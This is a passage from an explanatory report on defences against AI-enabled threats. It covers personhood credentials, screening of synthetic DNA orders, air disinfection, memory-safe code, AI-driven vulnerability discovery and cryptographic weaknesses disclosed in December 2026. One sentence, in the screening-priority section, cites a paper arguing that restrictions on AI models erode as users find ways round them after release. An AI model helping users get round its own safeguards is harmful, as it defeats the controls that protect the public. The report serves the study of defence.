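where nobody can predict the result of F without k. The phone also proves that the issuer has certified its key, without revealing which key it is. The website sees the same pseudonym whenever the person returns, so it can refuse a second account. Two websites that compare records see unrelated pseudonyms, and the issuer cannot tell where the person has used the credential.

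Better AI does not help anyone obtain more credentials, so requiring them counts as hardening against bulk fake accounts. Credentials do not show that a person is at the keyboard, because the owner may let an AI agent use the account. They would help pollsters who worry about one fraudster with hundreds of accounts, but not a teacher, who already knows which student handed in the essay.

The privacy objection begins at enrolment, when an issuer must ensure that nobody signs up twice. The World project, formerly Worldcoin, does this by scanning people's irises. Kenya suspended the project's registrations in 2023, and in 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data there. Pseudonyms protect people only if websites do not also ask for a name. Westwood warns that identity checks raise particular concerns in surveys on sensitive topics, and Mercer's results suggest that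 the people such checks deter may be the more honest ones.

Credentials would also exclude people who lack identity documents or a suitable phone, or who refuse a scan. If most websites required a credential, losing it could cut someone off from work, services and public debate until the issuer replaced it.

That dependence gives the issuer power over its users. A government that could refuse or cancel credentials could silence critics without asking any website to remove a post. Several independent issuers would reduce this power, but a person could then collect a credential from each one. The issuers could prevent this by comparing their lists, but that would bring back the central register that having several issuers was meant to avoid.

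## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biological design can do no harm until somebody turns it into molecules. Most laboratories buy those molecules from specialist companies, which can check an order before they ship it. There is no similar order to check for a website, or for text and images, which anyone with a computer can produce.

### What the companies sell

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T, and the order of the units is called its sequence. A customer submits a sequence on a company's website, and the company makes the matching DNA and posts it. Companies also sell RNA, a related molecule, this way. DNA and RNA are both nucleic acids. Researchers use them to develop vaccines, medicines, diagnostic tests and crops. Some laboratories also own a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on site.

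*Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, values the US market for synthetic DNA at $1.6 billion in 2024 and projects $9.3 billion by 2034. Synthetic DNA speeds up vaccine research, but suppliers could also sell it to someone who wants to make a pathogen. Christine Wormuth of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, describes the purchase of synthetic DNA as the point where digital ideas become physical reality, and therefore the moment to look for misuse.

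People disagree about how much AI raises the danger. The Substack writer oliviahelens, who works on biosecurity policy at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, notes that as of mid-2025, AI had no significant measured effect on novices' ability to make biological weapons. Models have since improved on every biology benchmark, including tests of practical laboratory knowledge.

### Checking the order and checking the customer

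Synthesis companies that screen orders use software to compare each order with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software finds a match, an employee asks what the customer wants the DNA for and whether they have the authority to use it.

Screening is a form of detection, and very few of its alarms involve a real threat. A laboratory developing a vaccine against a dangerous virus may need parts of that virus, so a match is poor evidence of bad intent. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 500, and one of those comes from someone who means harm. Only 0.2% of the alarms then concern a hostile customer. But if each alarm takes an employee an hour to resolve, the company spends 500 hours a year on them, about a quarter of one person's job. The customer loses little, since the DNA takes time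 to make anyway.

Like other detectors, screening software has to be updated as AI advances. In October 2025 a Microsoft-led team reported in *Science* that such software had missed some proteins redesigned by AI, and major providers then updated their screening (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026, *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*).

NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated protein designs without degrading how the proteins work. A company that found the watermark would know which tool had produced the design. As with pictures, a missing watermark would not prove that a design was made without AI.

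In the second check, the company verifies who is ordering and whether they have a legitimate use for the product, a procedure that banks call "know your customer". Using AI to change a design does not give the customer a laboratory, an employer or a licence, so customer verification is closer to hardening than sequence screening is. It is also a permission rule, whereas sequence screening is an exclusion rule. It is not hardening in the strict sense, because an employee still has to judge whether the evidence of identity and the stated purpose are good enough.

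Both checks happen before delivery, so the company still has the DNA if either one flags the order. The company also keeps a record of who ordered what, which investigators can start from.

### The United States: from guidance to a funding condition

Concern about synthetic DNA dates from 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Companies acted before governments did. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first screening software to private developers in the mid-2000s. Gene synthesis companies then formed consortia, and the best known, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), wrote a common protocol for its members. The US government issued its first guidance in 2010 as a voluntary best practice.

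The 2024 Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening was the first federal attempt to attach a penalty to a failure to screen. It required anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that screened, although suppliers largely certified their own compliance. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Until the replacement appeared, the framework's page on the website of ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, had only a notice that a new framework was coming.

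The replacement took 15 months longer than the order allowed. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which comes into force in stages until October 2027. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* set out the main changes:

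- **Suppliers.** Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy from "Adherent Suppliers" on a public government list. These suppliers must send orders to a screener that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.
- **Testing.** NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screeners and suppliers by playing the part of an adversary.
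- **Benchtop machines.** A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.
- **Penalties.** A violation can cost a researcher their funding at once and bar them from federal money for up to five years. It can also count against their whole institution.

The rule for benchtop machines is the closest of the four to hardening. A machine that will not start without permission does not rely on its owner to be vigilant, although the permission still comes from a detector.

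The testing matters because a company that sells screening, or pays for it, has little reason to publicise its failures. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the step from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to the Chinese article *New US Rules on Synthetic DNA* (Wang, 2026), which retells a report in Science. But he pointed out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funding. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who also welcomed the policy, expects it to give university biosafety officers much more work.

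### What Congress could add

The policy is enforced through federal grants, so it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may screen them all but is not required to. A future president could also rewrite the policy.

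Two bipartisan bills would go further. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. H.R. 10197 is its counterpart in the House. NTI wants Congress to merge the two into a single law that covers every supplier, has the Commerce Department write binding rules within a year, and has NIST test the screeners. Neither bill had passed by early December 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress. Legislators in New York and California have introduced their own bills.

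The industry that the bills would regulate largely supports them. An open letter of 3 June 2026, reprinted as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. The Foundation for American Innovation, which helped to organise the letter, reports in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and leaders of the American companies that make synthetic DNA.

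Companies that screen orders have a commercial reason to want a law that requires every provider to screen. Zakaria and colleagues describe a free-rider problem, in which a provider that does little or no screening can charge less, deliver faster and ask fewer questions, while the careful provider pays for a benefit that everyone shares. Such a law would remove the careful provider's disadvantage.

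Mandatory screening could also hurt small firms, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more orders. Mehta and Hopkins take this risk seriously and suggest that independent screening services, working to public NIST standards, would spare small firms from building their own systems. AEI is largely unpersuaded, arguing that the market is competitive and fragmented, that cheap screening tools exist, and that regulators could adapt the rules to different kinds of business. The effect on small firms will depend on details that Congress has not settled.

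### Britain, the European Union and other countries

Britain relies on voluntary guidance. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published in October 2024, covers sequence and customer checks, responses to suspicious orders, and benchtop machines. Britain has no equivalent of the American funding condition.

The European Commission proposed a binding rule in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. It would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU, whoever the customer is, so it would reach further than the American policy. Member states would audit providers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. In a comparison current to March 2026, Mehta and Hopkins expected adoption in 2027.

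| Place | Instrument | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy, November 2026 | In force in stages until October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and through them their suppliers |
| United States | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Before Congress | Would extend duties to the private market |
| Britain | Screening guidance, 2024 | Voluntary | Nobody |
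| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed 2025 | Not yet law | Would bind all providers in the EU |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Stalled over rules on genetic modification | Would bind providers |

An international technical standard, ISO 20688-2, has specified how to screen orders since 2024, but countries and companies are free to ignore it.

National rules can still affect companies abroad. American buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign companies must meet American conditions to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a US law covering the whole market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. China offers some support for this view. It had no national screening rules when they wrote, but large Chinese providers such as BGI have joined the IGSC and attest that they screen.

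### How many providers screen

*Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (Engineering Biology Research Consortium, 2022) reported the IGSC's own estimate that its members had about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis capacity. Counting providers instead of capacity gives a very different impression. Zakaria and colleagues, using a map kept by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science in Geneva, found that only 69 of more than 700 known providers, under 10%, had screening that outsiders could identify.

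Both figures can be true because the first measures capacity, which large companies dominate, and the second counts companies, most of which are small. The count of 69 also omits any company that screens without saying so. EBRC itself warned that nobody knew what share of commercial DNA had been screened.

The difference affects how close the industry is to an adequate level of screening. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* argues that about 80% of commercial providers need to screen before the risk falls meaningfully, and that coverage short of 100% can work because screening also deters people and helps investigators. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, has a similar target for 2030. It wants more than 80% of providers to check both orders and customers and 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, while legitimate customers can still buy DNA cheaply and easily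 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The target counts companies, so the figure of 69 is the relevant starting point, and the industry is a long way from the target.

Zakaria and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to missing rules, cost and uncertainty about what to do, rather than opposition. They would have small providers start with a basic sequence check and simple proof of identity and add more demanding checks later, because a company that cannot meet an advanced standard may otherwise do nothing. They also cite analyses from Britain and the EU in which the expected benefits of screening exceeded its costs. The cost estimates are firmer than the benefit estimates, which depend on guesses about how likely an attack is.

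### Defences that work on any pathogen

Screening tries to stop a dangerous molecule from reaching the wrong person. Physical and medical defences limit the harm once a disease is spreading, whether it came from an animal, an accident or an attack. They don't depend on anyone recognising the design or knowing that there was one.

**Ventilation and air disinfection.** A standard model of airborne infection, known as the Wells–Riley equation, gives the chance that a person sharing a room with infected people catches the disease:

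P = 1 − exp(−I × q × b × t / Q).

I is the number of infected people, q the infectious doses each gives off per hour, b the volume of air a person breathes per hour, t the time in hours, and Q the volume of clean air supplied per hour. Suppose one infected person, who gives off 20 doses an hour, spends eight hours in a room with 29 others, and each person breathes half a cubic metre of air an hour. The table shows the effect of more clean air and of respirators, which are close-fitting masks that filter the air. We assume a respirator cuts the infectious doses its wearer inhales to a tenth, the protection expected of a properly fitted one under US workplace rules.

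| Conditions | Chance of infection for each person | Expected infections among 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m³ of clean air an hour | 18% | 5.3 |
| 1,200 m³ an hour | 6% | 1.9 |
| 400 m³ an hour and respirators | 2% | 0.6 |
| 1,200 m³ an hour and respirators | 0.7% | 0.2 |

The effects of the two measures multiply, because the air passing through the filter is already cleaner. Neither makes infection impossible, and a more contagious disease requires more clean air for the same protection, so this hardening is weaker than a passkey's. The equation also assumes that air mixes evenly, so it understates the risk to someone sitting next to the infected person.

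Experiments support the principle. *Upper-Room Ultraviolet Light and Negative Air Ionization to Prevent Tuberculosis Transmission* (Escombe et al., 2009) describes an experiment in which air from a hospital ward in Lima was piped to groups of guinea pigs. Tuberculosis infected 35% of the animals that breathed untreated air, but 9.5% of those that breathed the ward's air while ultraviolet lamps were on near its ceiling. A newer method, far-UVC, uses a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates skin, so the lamps can shine on an occupied room. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie et al., 2022), this method cut the level of airborne bacteria by 98%.

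Results from a test chamber may not hold in a school, because children also meet on the bus and at home. At IFP, oliviahelens and colleagues want the US health department to fund large trials of far-UVC and glycol vapours, two ways of disinfecting air, before officials recommend either. Ordinary filters and fans can be used without waiting for such trials. If a portable filter that cleans 400 m³ an hour cost $250, raising a room from 400 to 1,200 m³ an hour would take two more filters and cost $500. For three million classrooms, that comes to $1.5 billion, plus electricity and replacement filters. The building's owner would pay, but everyone its occupants meet would benefit, so IFP proposes federal incentives.

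**Protective equipment.** A respirator protects its wearer against any airborne pathogen, but only while they wear it. In *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, Abaluck and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial in 600 villages in Bangladesh, giving out masks and promoting their use. The share of people wearing a mask properly rose from 13% to 42%. In villages that received surgical masks, which fit more loosely than respirators, symptomatic infections confirmed by a blood test fell by 11%. The trial measured the effect of promoting masks when most people still went without, so a fitted respirator worn all day could protect a health worker much more.

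Readiness depends on having the equipment before an outbreak, because factories can't meet the sudden demand once it starts. In March 2020 the US health department said its stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the country would need in a severe pandemic. Giving 20 million essential workers a $1 respirator every day for 90 days would take 1.8 billion respirators and cost roughly $1.8 billion. If they last five years in storage, replacing them would cost about $360 million a year. A stockpile is easy to neglect because the spending looks wasted in years without a pandemic. IFP's first request to Congress under this heading is for sustained funding.

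Britain authorised a Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast but still too late for the first waves. Two approaches could shorten the wait. One is a broad vaccine that protects against a whole family of viruses, which doctors could give before anyone knew which member would cause the next outbreak. Researchers have worked on universal influenza vaccines for many years without bringing one into general use, so broad vaccines are the least ready of the physical and medical defences. The other is to keep factories staffed and running between emergencies so that they can switch quickly to a new product.

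Broad-spectrum antivirals, which act on many viruses, face commercial as well as scientific problems, because a company cannot sell a drug for a pandemic that has not happened. IFP proposes that the government promise in advance to buy them. The promise costs little if no company succeeds.

### Watching for outbreaks

Disease surveillance detects the spread of a disease, not the intent behind it. Health agencies test sewage, travellers and patients for signs of infection, which are present however the disease began. An ordinary test finds only the pathogen it was designed for, but metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Working out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate is a separate task, which *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) discusses as attribution.

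Time is what surveillance gains. If an outbreak doubles every d days, then after t days the number of cases has grown by a factor of

2^(t/d).

With cases doubling every four days, finding the outbreak 12 days sooner means finding it at an eighth of the size, for example at 1,000 cases instead of 8,000. The gain disappears if officials spend those 12 days deciding what to do or have no respirators to hand out.

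False alarms cause fewer problems here than in most of the other cases, because a laboratory can retest the sample or take another from the same place the next day. The running costs are also modest. IFP would spend $80 million a year to add metagenomic sequencing to existing US sampling of travellers, sewage and patients. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, at Harvard, want the law to set minimum standards for coverage and detection time, and they want a trust fund to pay for the network over several years. The fund is meant to keep readiness from depending on the annual budget, which is also IFP's aim for the stockpile.

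### Screening first or physical protection first?

IFP argues that screening should come first because synthetic DNA is the point in the chain where a small effort achieves most. Almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen passes through it, and a small number of companies and countries supply complex genes. Screening can also prevent illness that every later defence only reduces, and it costs little compared with refitting buildings. Restrictions on AI models could also act early, though Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these weaken as users find ways to get more out of a model after its release.

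People who would put more weight on physical protection reply that screening addresses only deliberate misuse. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, in the report that Wang retells, calls screening necessary but only one of many tools, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness against any pandemic, natural or not. Clean air would also reduce influenza in ordinary winters. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues add that resilience can deter attacks, since an attacker has less to gain from a disease that a country can contain.

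The choice between screening and physical protection depends largely on how much of the danger is deliberate. Screening reduces the total expected harm from future outbreaks by the share that would come from misuse of synthetic DNA, multiplied by the share of that misuse it prevents. Physical protection, such as ventilation and stockpiles, reduces the harm of any outbreak, deliberate or not. If misuse accounts for 20% of expected harm and screening prevents half of it, screening removes 10% of the total, and physical protection does better if it reduces the harm of outbreaks by more than 10%. If misuse accounts for 80% and screening still prevents half of it, screening removes 40%, which would be hard for physical protection to match.

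Nobody has a reliable estimate of D. The past is a poor guide because the concern is that AI will make deliberate attacks more likely. The comparison also leaves out cost, and a cheap measure that removes 10% can be a better first purchase than an expensive one that removes 30%.

According to oliviahelens, attacks take less time and money than defences and gain more from AI, because an attacker mostly lacks knowledge while a defender mostly lacks factories and equipment. This favours screening, which can take effect soonest, since the American policy should be in full force by October 2027 and a stockpile or a new vaccine takes years. It is also a reason to start the slow measures now, because an order placed after an outbreak begins comes too late. IFP accordingly recommends screening, surveillance and physical protection together. This is feasible because the $80 million a year for surveillance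 and the $360 million for respirators in the example above would not compete with screening for money, since DNA companies and their customers would pay most of the cost of screening.

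## Memory-safe code and the search for software flaws

Writing software in a memory-safe language rules out a whole class of flaws in advance, much as clean air lowers the risk of infection whichever pathogen is in the room. The alternative is to search finished programs for flaws and repair them one by one. AI has made that search much faster for both defenders and attackers.

### What a memory-safety flaw is

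A running program keeps its data in the computer's memory, which works like a long row of numbered boxes. Suppose a program sets aside 20 boxes for a customer's name and someone sends 50 characters. If nothing checks the length, the program overwrites the neighbouring 30 boxes with the extra characters. Those boxes may hold data that controls what the program does next, so an attacker can sometimes use the mistake to take over the program. In another common flaw, a program gives up some boxes for reuse but later reads them as if they still held the old data.

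Most operating systems are written in C and C++, which leave the programmer to prevent such mistakes. A memory-safe language prevents them automatically. In Java or Python, asking for box 21 when there are only 20 stops the program with an error, and the language frees memory only when nothing refers to it. Rust, a newer language used for the same jobs as C++, does much of the checking before the program runs. Each piece of data has one owner in the code, and the compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects code that might use the data after its owner has released it.

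A bad input can still crash a memory-safe program, but it no longer gives the attacker control. Memory safety doesn't prevent other mistakes, such as showing a customer's account without asking for a password.

### Android since 2019

Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. That year, memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. By 2024 they made up 24%, according to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). In 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time, according to Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

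The share of memory-safety flaws can also fall because other flaws increase, so the counts matter too. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety flaws in Android for 2019, and Google projected 36 for all of 2024 from the 27 it had recorded by September, a fall of 84%. Combined with the shares, these counts imply that other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to about 114, perhaps partly because Android had grown.

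Rust code can still contain memory-safety flaws, because low-level work sometimes requires code that the compiler cannot fully check. Programmers mark such code "unsafe", and it makes up about 4% of Android's Rust. In 2025 the Android team found a memory-safety flaw there before the code reached a public release. One flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust is 0.2 per million, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. One flaw is a small sample, but even with four or five more, the rate would still be hundreds of times lower. However, the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to search it.

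Hardening often makes systems less convenient for users or staff, but Vander Stoep reports that Rust made development faster. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and programmers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. The comparison covers changes of similar size by overlapping groups of Google programmers, but teams may have chosen Rust for easier tasks.

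### Why changing only new code works

Most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe in 2024. The number of flaws fell anyway because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and people find and fix them as the code ages. If λ is the average lifetime of a flaw, the share of flaws that remain after t years is

exp(−t/λ).

Google's data for Android and Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, fit an average flaw lifetime of about 2.5 years. With that lifetime, five-year-old code has about 14% as many flaws per line as new code. A broader study of open-source software implies an average lifetime of about four years, which would put five-year-old code at 29%.

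If programmers add 100 memory-safety flaws to a program each year and each flaw lasts 2.5 years on average, the program settles at 250 flaws. The table compares two responses. In the first, a single large search removes three-quarters of the flaws, and programmers then carry on as before. In the second, programmers write all new code in a memory-safe language and make no special effort on the old code.

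| Years later | Flaws after one large search | Flaws after switching languages for new code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 250 |
| 1 | 124 | 168 |
| 2.5 | 181 | 92 |
| 5 | 225 | 34 |

The search is ahead for about 17 months, and then new flaws offset its gains. A permanent search would do better. If AI cut the average lifetime of a flaw to six months, the program would settle at 50 flaws even if its programming language stayed the same, but programmers would have to keep fixing 100 flaws a year.

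One weakness of the formula is that it reflects how fast people found flaws before AI tools became widespread. If a model can search 20-year-old code cheaply, it may find flaws that everyone had missed, in which case old code would be less safe than Google's figures suggest.

### Finding flaws with AI

Fuzzing, an automated testing method older than generative AI, feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones make it fail. It finds many memory errors but cannot show that none remain, and Google notes that vulnerabilities have turned up in extensively fuzzed code. A language model can also read the code, suggest what might go wrong and write a test to find out. Searching for flaws is a form of detection, but a developer can often check an alarm by reproducing the failure, which is not possible for an essay suspected of being AI-written.

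DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested the approach in a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of real software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In the semi-final a year earlier, they found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

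The 54 planted flaws are the teams' combined total, so no single system necessarily found close to that many. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The teams also found 18 real flaws and wrote 11 patches for them. DARPA then paid finalists to search important open-source software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more vulnerabilities, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

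The AI company Anthropic began a larger search in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. By 22 May these organisations had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

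Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 of these serious reports and confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, but only 62.4% as high or critical. About one in ten of the checked reports was false, a far lower share than most of the detectors in earlier sections could achieve on rare fakes. Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them.

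| Search | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA final, planted flaws | 54 of 63 | 43 |
| DARPA final, real flaws | 18 | 11 patches written |
| Mozilla, Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 |
| Anthropic, serious flaws reported to open-source projects | 530 | 75 by 22 May 2026 |

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at this work. Anthropic had already answered some of these criticisms, saying that it keeps details secret until users have had time to update, that many of the reports were still within the usual 90-day period for a fix, and that some projects repair flaws without announcing it. It also acknowledged that the volunteers who maintain open-source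 software were overloaded, and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

### Why defenders may gain or lose

A company that searches its own software for flaws has the source code, the design documents and a safe copy to test, while an outsider often has only the finished program. This advantage disappears for open-source software, because attackers can read the source code too.

Defenders may also get the strongest models first. In June 2026 Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). This head start lasts only until attackers have models of similar ability. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, wrote in an open letter that there was "a limited window" to strengthen defences. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) put the window at months.

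Attackers gain from the delay between finding a flaw and removing it from every computer. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and users then had to install the patch. If half the remaining machines update every 30 days, an eighth are still exposed after 90 days, or 125,000 out of a million. Releasing a patch can even increase the danger to these machines, because attackers use AI to work out from the patch which flaw it repairs. Google described this practice in November 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told the reporters that AI was still not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them.

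Some machines never get a patch because the manufacturer has closed or no longer supports the product. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, when many computers still ran it. A flaw that AI finds in an unsupported system helps the attacker more than the owner. The owner can replace the machine or disconnect it from the internet, which removes that part of the attack surface without fixing the flaw.

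### The November 2026 outages

Hurried patching can stop a system from working. On 17 November 2026 NSANet, which staff at the US National Security Agency (NSA) use to share classified information, began to fail, and the disruption lasted three days. NSA attributed it to "scheduled routine maintenance", but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed patches that fixed flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Some systems did not restart as expected after patching, Clayton said in a television interview quoted by Matishak (2026) in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*.

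Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that AI had helped find serious PHP flaws the month before. In *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, a source confirmed Clayton's explanation to Matishak (2026), but it was not known whether AI or a person had found the flaw behind this patch.

Clayton's explanation did not cover the other failures that month. Microsoft 365 failed on 11 November, and two days later a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase and Apple also had outages. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and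 Apple an internal update. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reported that banks had also blamed patches for flaws found by AI, but the companies did not do so in their public statements.

The NSA case is therefore the only one that an official publicly tied to security patching. It still illustrates a conflict between patching quickly and keeping systems running, which code without the flaw avoids because it needs no emergency patch. Anthropic advises organisations to spend less time testing patches before installing them, because attackers now exploit flaws sooner. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can cause more downtime. Clayton expected more outages as companies and agencies modernised old systems,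 according to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026).

### Rewriting old code by machine

Replacing old code would remove its memory-safety flaws without waiting for anyone to find them. Google advises against rewriting everything, because old code has already lost most of its flaws, and prefers to make new Rust code work smoothly with existing C++. It still rewrites selected parts, such as the Chromium components that read PNG images, web fonts and JSON, which all handle data from untrusted sources. Google (2025) explained that Android's Quick Share also uses Rust to exchange files with Apple's AirDrop.

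DARPA's TRACTOR programme ("Translating All C to Rust") began in 2024 and aims to make wholesale rewriting affordable by automating it to the standard of a skilled Rust programmer. Simple conversion tools already exist, but they reproduce C's patterns in Rust code marked "unsafe", which keeps the flaws. A better translator has to work out details that aren't written in the C code, such as how long a list may be and which part of the program should release its memory. DARPA's approach combines language models with software that analyses how the original program behaves.

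The translation must also do everything the original did, including odd behaviour that other programs depend on. Developers can run both versions on millions of inputs and compare the results, but they can't try every input. If a translator handles 99% of a program's 10,000 functions correctly, 100 are still wrong. The new version may also have logical errors that developers had fixed in the old one over years of use. The case for translation is therefore strongest where memory flaws do the most damage and weakest for old code that handles no outside data.

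### Proving software correct

In formal verification, engineers write an exact specification of what a program should do, then prove that the code meets it for every input, and a computer checks each step of the proof. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers published a proof in 2009. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took around 20 person-years, including the development of methods and tools that later projects could reuse.

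At that rate, writing proofs for the 54 million lines of code in DARPA's final would take about 124,000 person-years. Engineers have therefore mostly reserved proofs for small, critical components, such as cryptographic code and the parts that keep programs separate. AI could greatly reduce the human work by writing the proofs, since a computer can check a proof no matter who or what wrote it.

Someone still has to decide what to prove. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), writing about AI's mathematical results, notes that a machine-checked proof depends heavily on how people state the theorem, and that experts often have to check the statement. Likewise, if the specification of a banking program omits the rule that customers may see only their own accounts, a program that breaks the rule can still have a valid proof. A proof also rests on assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed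 that the hardware, the compiler and a small amount of low-level code worked correctly.

### When the mathematics underneath is weak

Different hardened systems can rely on the same assumption. Passkeys, signed payments, authenticated email and signed photographs all depend on cryptography, so a weakness in a widely used algorithm could undermine several of them at once, even if every program involved were memory-safe and formally verified.

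This objection became much more concrete in December 2026. On 2 December the US cyber agencies ONCD, NSA, and CISA announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The US standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist future quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and are unaffected.

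The announcement is easy to confuse with research that Anthropic published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new standards, but *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) separates the two. The lattice results have no practical effect on today's systems, but *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in one family of lattices. On 3 December, before the companies' statement, experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that they had no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should switch quickly anyway.

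Detection would be little help against a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm. A victim couldn't notice an eavesdropper recording encrypted messages and decoding them on a private computer. If a weakness let someone forge a digital signature, the forgery would pass the same mathematical check as a genuine one. A patch to the surrounding software wouldn't help either, so the remedy is to replace the algorithm.

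Replacement also has to happen well before an attack becomes practical. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. If data must stay secret for x years, switching takes y years and attackers will be able to break the old algorithm in z years, some secrets will leak when

x + y > z.

A hospital that must protect records for ten years and needs three years to switch algorithms is too late if the old algorithm will stay secure for only 12 more years. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and a new algorithm cannot protect what they have copied.

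An executive order from June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

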